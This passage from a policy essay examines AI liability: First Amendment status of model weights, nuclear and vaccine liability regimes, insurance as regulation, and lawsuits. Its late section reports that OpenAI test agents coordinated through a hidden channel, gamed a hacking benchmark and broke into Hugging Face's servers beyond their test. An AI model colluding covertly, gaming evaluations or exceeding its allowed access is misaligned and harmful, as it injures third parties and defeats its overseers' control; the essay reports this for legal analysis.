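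Marking an AI paper secret would not by itself restrain a publisher. But if the government went to court to stop publication, Mark says, it would be seeking a classic prior restraint and would have to meet Justice Stewart's test. In 2025 he doubted that it could, because officials in 1979 had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, while the government had no comparable evidence about AI. Stewart's test comes from a concurring opinion, so it is less binding than Mark implies, though Judge Warren applied much the same test in the 1979 case.

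Requiring approval before a model is released would be easier to defend in court. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the licensing authority has clear standards, decides quickly, bears the burden of justifying a refusal and faces prompt review by a judge. Mark adds that these safeguards may be unnecessary if the scheme regulates what models do rather than the ideas they express. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must substantially serve an important public interest. A rule aimed at particular content faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

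A test of whether a model tries to escape human control looks like regulation of conduct, but a court might well apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether it explains how to make a biological weapon, because that depends on what the model's text says. Mark thinks the government could still win under strict scrutiny, and relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently of those groups, and a company that posts model weights for anyone to download is not working with terrorists, even if some terrorists download them.

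Mark also concedes that safety tests could affect lawful speech, because training a model to avoid one kind of answer can unintentionally change its other answers. Even a sound scheme would need a new statute because, he finds, no existing agency has the authority to run it.

### Why *Bernstein* does not settle the matter

Mark's distinction between algorithms and weights draws on *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It treated his source code, which people can read, as expression because cryptographers used such code to share and test ideas.

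Object code is source code translated into instructions that a computer can run. Mark says that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, and he thinks weights resemble it. But Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, points out that the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, because the panel had no evidence of how people used such code to communicate. The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the whole opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, even on source code.

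Two other appeals courts did leave binding decisions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended this to object code that one programmer shares with another, which weakens Mark's comparison. Yet it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Courts could treat weights the same way, protecting them as speech to some extent while letting the government regulate their function.

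### The case for treating weights as speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, nearly reverses Mark's ranking. He thinks algorithms mostly tell a machine how to do something, so courts should usually apply a lenient test to them. A language model's weights, by contrast, are data that represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expressive even when algorithms sort it, and Paradis sees no reason for that protection to end when a developer turns the collection into weights.

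One objection to treating model weights as speech is that nobody can read them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare that weights function solely as instructions for machines. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing them as conduct. Paradis replies that nobody can read the surface of a CD either, yet the music on it is speech, and that a digital image also needs an algorithm to decode it. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, so its weights carry a point of view.

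The comparison to a CD is limited because a CD plays back a song someone recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Paradis acknowledges that weights transform their source far more than a recording does, but says existing doctrine gives no reason to treat that difference as important.

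Paradis's argument seems strongest against a law that controls which ideas a model may learn. A ban on training with Fox News transcripts would target opinions, however judges classified the resulting model weights. The argument is weaker against a rule that applies only if a model can help someone make a pathogen. Paradis accepts that laws may stop AI systems from giving dangerous instructions, and that national security rules sometimes survive strict scrutiny.

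### The 2026 ruling on printable guns

No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest recent ruling is one Krause wrote for the Third Circuit in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making untraceable guns with a 3D printer. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

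Krause rejected that. She wrote that code can be speech, but that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas. A court should look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. The ability to convey something is not enough, since robbing a bank also shows people how to rob one. The company lost because its complaint never explained what the files did or expressed, and it had declined a chance to amend the complaint. The court did not decide whether gun files of this kind are speech.

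Under this approach, the treatment of the same weights might depend on who publishes them and why. A researcher who publishes them so that colleagues can study how the model represents language would have a claim much like Bernstein's, while a company that releases them so that customers can run the model would probably struggle to make one. It is hard to write one rule for all releases because the file is identical in both cases.

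The Supreme Court may take up the question. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expression, and claims that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The petition was still pending in early December. A separate ruling in August, reported in CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, protected Anthropic's criticism of the government, which is ordinary speech.

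Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment protections while it remains unsettled whether weights are speech. This seems a small burden, since the government would only have accepted some avoidable deadlines and court review if weights turn out not to be speech. Without those protections, a judge could strike down the scheme if weights are speech, after companies and officials have spent years relying on it.

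## Special liability rules for nuclear accidents and vaccines

Governments use licences and secrecy to prevent disasters, but they must also decide who pays if one happens. The US Congress feared that ordinary tort law would drive away companies the public needed to supply nuclear power and vaccines, so it wrote special rules on whom victims can sue and how much they can recover.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

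Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to build reactors. Insurers offered at most $60 million of cover, and an accident might cost far more than a power company owned. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy that $60 million of insurance, provided up to $500 million more in public money, and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress expected to need the Act for only ten years, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, it now runs to the end of 2065.

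From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the public money with charges on the industry. For a large power reactor, the Act now works as follows.

1. The operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.
2. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, all operators share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They can pay in instalments of roughly $25 million a year.
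3. Before payments exceed 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.
4. If claims may exceed both layers, operators can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
5. Above that, nobody owes the victims anything. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but a future Congress could decide to pay little.

Victims normally rely on the tort law of their state, which may require them to prove negligence. Since 1966 the Price-Anderson Act has made an exception for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which the regulator declares if a substantial release of radiation has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage off the site. The defendants then give up several defences, including the arguments that they took reasonable care and that the victim was careless. Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their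 losses.

Insurers paid claims after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 even though the regulator did not declare an extraordinary occurrence. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. About 2,000 residents later sued over illnesses, but they lost or gave up because they could not show they had received a harmful dose of radiation.

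All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and American Nuclear Insurers writes its site policy to fit closely with the standard exclusion. The exclusion lets an insurer commit a known sum to the pool without also facing claims from thousands of homeowners after the same accident. But a family whose house becomes radioactive cannot claim on its home insurance, and if the pool runs out, the family depends on Congress for compensation.

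### How far the money would go

With 95 reactors in the pool, the operators' shares come to about $15 billion. The site's own insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion, and the 5% surcharge raises it to about $16.3 billion.

The 2011 Fukushima accident cost far more. An earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). According to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), the company had received about ¥11.7 trillion for compensation by 24 August 2026 and expected to pay out nearly all of it by the end of September. That is about $80 billion at the exchange rate the Associated Press (2022) used, or almost five times the American total. The comparison is rough because the yen's value has changed a lot since 2011 and TEPCO's payments include some decontamination.

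The American money would also arrive slowly. At $25 million a year, an operator would need more than six years to pay its full share for one reactor. The payments depend on the other reactors continuing to earn revenue. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, and a similar shutdown in the United States would leave operators short of money when the payments were due.

### Whom the victims can sue

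The United States uses economic channelling, under which a victim can sue the reactor's designer or the maker of a faulty valve as well as the operator, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay the damages no matter who is liable. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 use legal channelling, under which victims can sue only the operator, who is liable even if it was not at fault. Victims therefore do not have to find out which supplier was at fault, and only one company needs to insure against the accident.

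Countries in these conventions can still set low limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers of cover under the Paris system, of at least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million. Together they would have covered about 2% of the compensation for Fukushima. Members can require more, and Germany sets no limit on an operator's liability.

Japan also channels liability to the operator and sets no cap. According to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026), an Osaka court ordered TEPCO on 2 September 2026 to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people over their evacuation, whether or not the company had been negligent. The court did not hold the government liable.

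TEPCO's unlimited liability gave victims a right to full compensation, but the company could not pay it all itself. The indemnity it had arranged with the government before the accident paid ¥188.9 billion, less than 2% of what TEPCO needed for compensation. Nearly all the rest came as grants from a state-backed body, which recovers the money from TEPCO and other nuclear companies over time. Government auditors said in 2022 that repayment might take more than 40 years. Japan thus improvised an industry-wide fund after the accident, while the United States had designed a much smaller one in advance.

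India changed its rules in December 2025. Its 2010 law had capped the operator's liability but let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment caused the accident. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this supplier liability a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, an insurance pool created in 2015 did not persuade them, largely because of its cost and the liability that remained.

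The new law, known as the SHANTI Act, ends an operator's automatic claim against suppliers of defective equipment, although the operator can still write one into its contract. It also doubles the maximum cap on an operator's liability to ₹30 billion. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the government covers the difference between the operator's cap and an overall limit of 300 million special drawing rights, a unit based on a basket of currencies. The Federal's *SHANTI Bill 2025 opens India’s nuclear sector to private participation* converts this limit to $410 million and notes that Union Carbide paid $470 million for the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. The gap between those two amounts is much wider after inflation, because the Bhopal settlement dates from 1989.

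Under the contract option, private law again shapes the supplier's incentives. An operator that fears an accident can demand a promise of compensation from its supplier, or pay more for a better valve. But an operator that would owe victims at most ₹30 billion has limited reason to insist on either, and a country eager for foreign reactors may have little bargaining power.

### The cap and punitive damages in the Supreme Court

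People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the original $560 million liability cap. A district court struck it down, partly because it thought the cap encouraged carelessness. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed. It considered the fund a fair substitute for a lawsuit, because a power company might run out of money long before paying $560 million and because Congress had promised to act if the fund fell short. The Court also doubted that the cap made operators careless, because they still needed a licence and an accident would probably hurt the operator more than anybody else.

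Three Mile Island, nine months later, fitted that last argument well, since the cleanup cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid the public. Fukushima did not, because compensation there has already passed half of the ¥22 trillion that TEPCO in 2022 expected the whole disaster to cost. An operator's own losses may therefore be a good deterrent against accidents whose damage stays mostly on the plant site, but they understate the harm from the large releases for which the liability cap matters.

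The US Supreme Court considered punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). Karen Silkwood worked at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her flat, and she died in a car crash the same month. Her estate sued over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 for the harm and $10 million in punitive damages.

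Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state jury could not punish a nuclear company. The Court rejected this by five votes to four. The majority said that when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, it had assumed victims would keep their claims under state law. As a result, a state jury can punish a company that has obeyed the federal radiation safety rules, even though the state cannot set its own. The majority admitted this tension but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

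In 1988 Congress banned punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government would have to pay under an indemnity agreement. The ban mainly helps contractors at government nuclear sites. It keeps taxpayers from paying a contractor's punitive damages, but it means contractors can be punished only through civil fines and criminal charges.

### What the cap is worth to operators

Victims or taxpayers bear the expected cost of accidents above the cap, and economists usually treat that cost as a subsidy to nuclear power. The United States has had no such accidents, so economists have to estimate the subsidy indirectly. One method uses the premium for the first layer of insurance to infer how likely insurers think a moderate loss is, then extrapolates to larger losses. The economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes used it in 1998 to estimate a subsidy of about $2.3 million per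 reactor per year, roughly a tenth of the figure they were correcting. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

The estimates differ so much because they depend on the assumed chance of a severe accident. An accident as costly as Fukushima would leave about $64 billion uncovered. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered loss is $640,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, roughly the worldwide rate so far (Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years), the expected loss is $6.4 million. Even that adds less than a tenth of a cent to each kilowatt-hour from a large reactor. The cap probably matters more as a guarantee to investors that one accident, at home or elsewhere, won't bring unlimited claims than as a saving on electricity.

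The nuclear industry replies that taxpayers have never paid a claim for an accident at a commercial power reactor, and that no other industry pledges so much money in advance. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts the total at about $16.1 billion. The lack of claims is a weak argument, because a guarantee has value even if nobody has used it. The size of the pool is a better argument, because without the Act, the victims of a company worth $5 billion might recover $5 billion at most. The subsidy estimates count every dollar above the cap, although victims would not have recovered many of those dollars under ordinary tort law either.

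### Vaccines and emergency medicines

Congress protected vaccine makers after a wave of lawsuits in the early 1980s, mostly over the whooping cough vaccine. Several companies had stopped production, prices had risen sharply and doctors faced shortages. Unlike most products, vaccines also benefit people who don't buy them. A maker cannot charge those people, so full liability for side effects may drive a vaccine off the market even when its benefits to society exceed its costs.

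The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation programme. A person who suffers a serious side effect files a claim against the health secretary in a special federal court. Claimants need not prove that the vaccine caused their injury if it is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination. Others must prove causation, but nobody has to prove fault. The programme limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. It has paid out more than $5 billion, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

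A claimant who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer for some wrongs, such as contaminating a batch. But in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a safer design was possible. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that nobody would then make manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advances. The tax gives them no reason to do so, because it stays the same however safe the design is. The pressure to improve designs has to come from licensing officials, doctors and the company's concern for its reputation.

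The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005 goes further. Once the health secretary declares an emergency or a credible risk of one, people who make, distribute or administer the listed vaccines, drugs and devices are immune from nearly all lawsuits over injuries. Claimants can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court in Washington, D.C. A separate fund pays for serious injuries, but claimants generally have only one year to apply, receive nothing for pain and suffering and cannot appeal to a court. By 2025 the fund had received more than 10,000 claims over Covid-19 products and paid fewer than a hundred.

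Immunity helped governments buy vaccines quickly in 2020, when no company could know about rare side effects. It works less well for the people vaccines injure. The 1986 programme weakens deterrence somewhat, but in return it compensates many victims who would have lost in court. The PREP Act weakens deterrence more, and very few victims have received compensation under it.

### Whether a careless company pays more

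All these laws compensate at least some victims, but compensation deters a company from taking risks only if the company must pay more when it takes more risk. The laws differ widely in how far they require this.

| Scheme | Who pays | Does a riskier company pay more? | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers, then all reactor operators | A little, through its premium | Damages above the cap |
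| Paris Convention | Operator's insurer, then governments | Yes, within the operator's layer | Claims against suppliers, and often damages above a cap |
| Japanese law | Operator, with state help | Yes, until its money runs out | Claims against suppliers |
| 1986 vaccine programme | Vaccine makers, through a flat tax | No | Claims over design, and large awards for pain |
| PREP Act | Taxpayers | Only for wilful misconduct | Nearly all lawsuits |

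Under the Price-Anderson Act, a company that owns one reactor and causes $16 billion in off-site damage would pay about $166 million in charges, or 1% of the loss. A competitor with one reactor and no part in the accident would pay the same. The $1.1 million insurance premium is roughly what a large reactor earns from a day's electricity, so even doubling it would hardly change how a company runs its plant.

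Equal shares give every operator a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares its findings among members. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes how the institute got a power company's top executives dismissed by passing its unheeded warnings to the board and the regulator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own jointly, requires its members to belong to the institute. It also sells them the $1.06 billion of cover for on-site damage that the regulator requires at each site. The fear of losing a plant, and of another company's accident closing the whole industry, probably deters carelessness more than the threat of damages does.

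### Limited liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes applying the nuclear model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the people and systems affected, such as a power grid.

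The developer's liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the businesses that use the model. Trout reasons that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act with less human direction. Every developer would have to carry insurance, and a cap on liability would keep premiums affordable.

Trout accepts that a cap on liability normally weakens deterrence. But a firm's assets already limit what it can lose, and he would set the cap well above what a developer could pay. He suspects that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less work without making them more careful. He also thinks compulsory insurance would correct developers' optimism, because a yearly premium makes a distant loss hard to ignore. This correction matters because the developer that most underestimates a danger may race furthest ahead.

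Extending exclusive liability from nuclear operators to AI developers would give a hospital or bank less reason to test a model before connecting it to critical equipment, because the business would face no claim. The developer may have little control over such customers, whereas a reactor's operator controls the plant. The developer could require tests by contract, as an Indian nuclear operator can require compensation from its supplier, but it would then have to monitor thousands of customers.

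The definition may also be harder to apply. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, which is why insurers can exclude nuclear accidents with some confidence. If a blackout follows a cyberattack in which an AI model wrote part of the code, people may argue for years over whether it was an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts such disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. An event that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe may leave nobody with losses to claim, so this half of the definition would have to trigger an investigation instead of damages.

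### Whether insurers would act as regulators

Trout's boldest claim is that insurers would inspect developers, model the risks, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, perhaps more effectively than public agencies currently could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines the evidence in more detail and qualifies the claim considerably. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from AI insurance, though it did not fund his later research.

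His best example is nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for sites that score badly. Its scores tend to match the regulator's reports and the industry institute's safety index. Because it has no competitor for this cover, it can pay for improvements without a rival copying them and undercutting its price.

This shows that an insurer can recognise a badly run plant, but not how many accidents it prevents, because federal inspectors and the industry institute visit the same plants. The scores might agree partly because the insurer reads the same reports. The insurer also has less at stake than it did in 1957, because the limit then was $60 million, worth nearly $700 million today, and is now $500 million.

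Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers put the chance of a serious reactor accident at about 1 in 400 per year. The main government-commissioned study had estimated 1 in 20,000, and Trout says later evidence from near misses supported the insurers' estimate. But American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. With one meltdown in the whole period, the actual rate lies between the two estimates. Insurers were probably right to distrust the official figure, but their own estimate looks too high for modern plants.

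Other kinds of insurance give mixed results. Trout finds that insurance for small, frequent pollution incidents sometimes makes firms less careful, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce accidents. A tank is easier to insure well than a new AI model because an inspector can check its age and walls. Insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about but can be ruined by others.

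Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a pessimistic lesson from insurance against cyberattacks, and Trout concedes much of it. Insurers can base a premium on a company's size and industry, but they struggle to judge how safe its technology is. Such a premium may discourage a developer from deploying a model too widely but give it little reason to make the model safer. If insurers know which precautions work, they can still refuse to cover developers that don't take them, as some do with companies that lack secure log-ins.

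The form of liability also affects what insurers do. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping the common standard low. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whatever the standard was, so it saves money only by preventing accidents or disputing claims. Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that owes victims nothing has nothing to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) criticise a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

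Trout's later article recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes for about $2 billion or more, without using an insurance company they own. He expects insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million unless the government intervenes. The government could encourage developers to form a joint insurer, as the nuclear companies did, and threaten to make insurance companies create a pool if the developers don't.

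The sums are small compared with the possible losses. In the earlier example of a firm with $100 billion in assets, the $200 million precaution would save the firm $50 million a year without insurance and $51 million with a fairly priced $2 billion policy, so the firm would still not take the precaution. Actual AI premiums would be much higher than fair ones. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the cover even for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, compared with about 0.2% for a nuclear site. A discount on such a premium could influence a developer, but only if the insurer could tell which developers deserved it.

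A joint AI insurer would also have few members. The nuclear pool spreads its $16 billion over 95 reactors, and six AI developers would each have to pledge more than $2.5 billion to match it. The developers would own the body meant to inspect them, and each would have to trust it with commercial secrets. Nuclear companies accepted such an arrangement partly because they rarely compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete for nearly all of theirs.

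## Lawsuits and insurance for harm from frontier AI

Congress has not created a liability regime for frontier AI developers like those for nuclear reactors and vaccines, so people harmed by an AI system must rely mainly on state tort law. In a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In July 2026, software that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and the incident shows which of these points are hard to prove.

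### A negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a complaint that draws on OpenAI's own account. According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get data that would improve their scores. OpenAI had run the test without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its role until nearly a week after the break-in, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

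Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a computer worm that escapes from a developer's test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought existing law could plausibly make the developer pay. Hugging Face would have a harder case to make, because the known harm was mostly copying. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, describes an unauthorised download of private code and data, some of which became public.

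Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. But the duty covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If Hugging Face's servers kept working and its files stayed intact, a court might treat its costs as purely financial loss and reject the claim, as the English court did with the auctioneers near Pirbright.

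A human hacker could not escape so easily, because the law treats deliberate intrusion more severely. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and its developer may not have intended the intrusion. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes treating OpenAI as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face would not need to prove carelessness, but where the law requires intent, a court would have to decide whether the model had it.

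To prove a breach of duty, Hugging Face could point to the missing filters and the delay in discovering the hack. Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment, the kind of mistake a jury can understand. OpenAI could answer that testers must remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, and that the industry has few settled standards for containing such tests.

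Courts also tend to ask narrow questions. After a car crash, Weil writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court would examine how OpenAI isolated its test network, but probably not whether OpenAI should have built such agents.

The developer holds much of the evidence, so Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior similarly says that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without studying the car's data.

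Causation would be unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI has described what its agents did. A California law, AB 316, also prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Most victims would have less evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank password is stolen by a thief using AI may never learn that AI was involved. When a criminal misuses a model, the court must also decide whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

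Hugging Face could sue for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and perhaps for lost business. Suppose these came to $5 million. Ordinary damages would cover that loss, but not the harm the agents might have done elsewhere. Porcaro describes the reported data loss as fairly benign, since the agents took answers to a hacking benchmark. But hundreds of agents had left a test and attacked a company for days without their developer connecting the attack to the test. If the test also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss from that risk was $100 million, 20 times the damages.

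### The lawsuit that followed

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power, so that researchers could build better defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) relays a CNN interview in which Delangue said that talks with OpenAI were good, and that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers. The $100 million was therefore a request for help rather than an estimate of damages, and OpenAI had little reason to provide it because any legal claim was uncertain.

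A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead on 29 September 2026 in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law. Only the owner or lessee of a computer can sue directly under that law, so LASST used California's Unfair Competition Law. It lets private parties who have lost money or property seek an injunction, but not damages, against unlawful business practices. To meet the loss requirement, LASST says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

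LASST may find it harder to prove what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports an allegation that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes a claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. If OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise its role, it seems unlikely to have had actual knowledge of this break-in, though staff may have ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

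The injunction might also achieve less than LASST hopes. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without permission. That is already illegal, and another accidental escape might not violate the injunction. LASST also wants a ban on knowingly using unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. That could cover reckless testing, but a judge would have to decide which tests are reckless.

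Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case of its kind over rogue AI systems. Other lawsuits concern what chatbots say. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case against Character.AI over harm to a teenager, but the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026. Settlements compensate victims sooner, but they leave courts with few chances to decide what reasonable care requires of a developer.

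### Victims in other countries

LASST's complaint also mentions attacks on Australian government websites. A foreign victim must find a court with jurisdiction over the developer and then collect any money the court awards. If the developer has no assets in Australia, collecting on an Australian judgment would depend on American state courts, which generally enforce foreign judgments for compensation but not foreign fines.

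European consumers will have a stronger claim. A European Union directive that applies from December 2026 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and a victim can sue the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. But the directive covers only losses such as injury, damaged property and corrupted private data. Only individuals can claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

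American product liability is less certain, because courts have not settled whether software is a product. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the standard American guide for judges has also treated claims about a product's design much like negligence claims since 1998. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability generally does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did in its test.

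Criminal law may not fill these gaps. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and may not cover a company that carelessly or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulation is in place and to support it afterwards. Courts can judge a new technology case by case without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one regulator. Courts also treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of negligence, so damages add to the cost of a violation.

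They doubt that this is enough for the largest dangers. Judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability, a company can pay only what it has, and a case may take years. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure any particular person in a way that tort law recognises.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. He contrasts AI with carbon dioxide emissions, which suit a tax because officials can estimate the harm from each tonne but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks AI is the reverse, because its risks are hard to measure in advance but its harms can often be traced to a developer.

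Weil also favours strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A regulator can only order companies to use precautions that already exist, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. This seems to be his best argument, though it does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

The two sides' positions overlap. Both want legislatures to clarify the law, and Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy enough cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. It resembles prior approval, except that an insurer or investor, rather than an official, decides whether the developer can go ahead.

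He also accepts that some harms need other rules. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI then rushes out an unsafe model to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta liable for the resulting accident, even if publishing the weights started the race.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether courts can make developers pay for catastrophes that have not happened.

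### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

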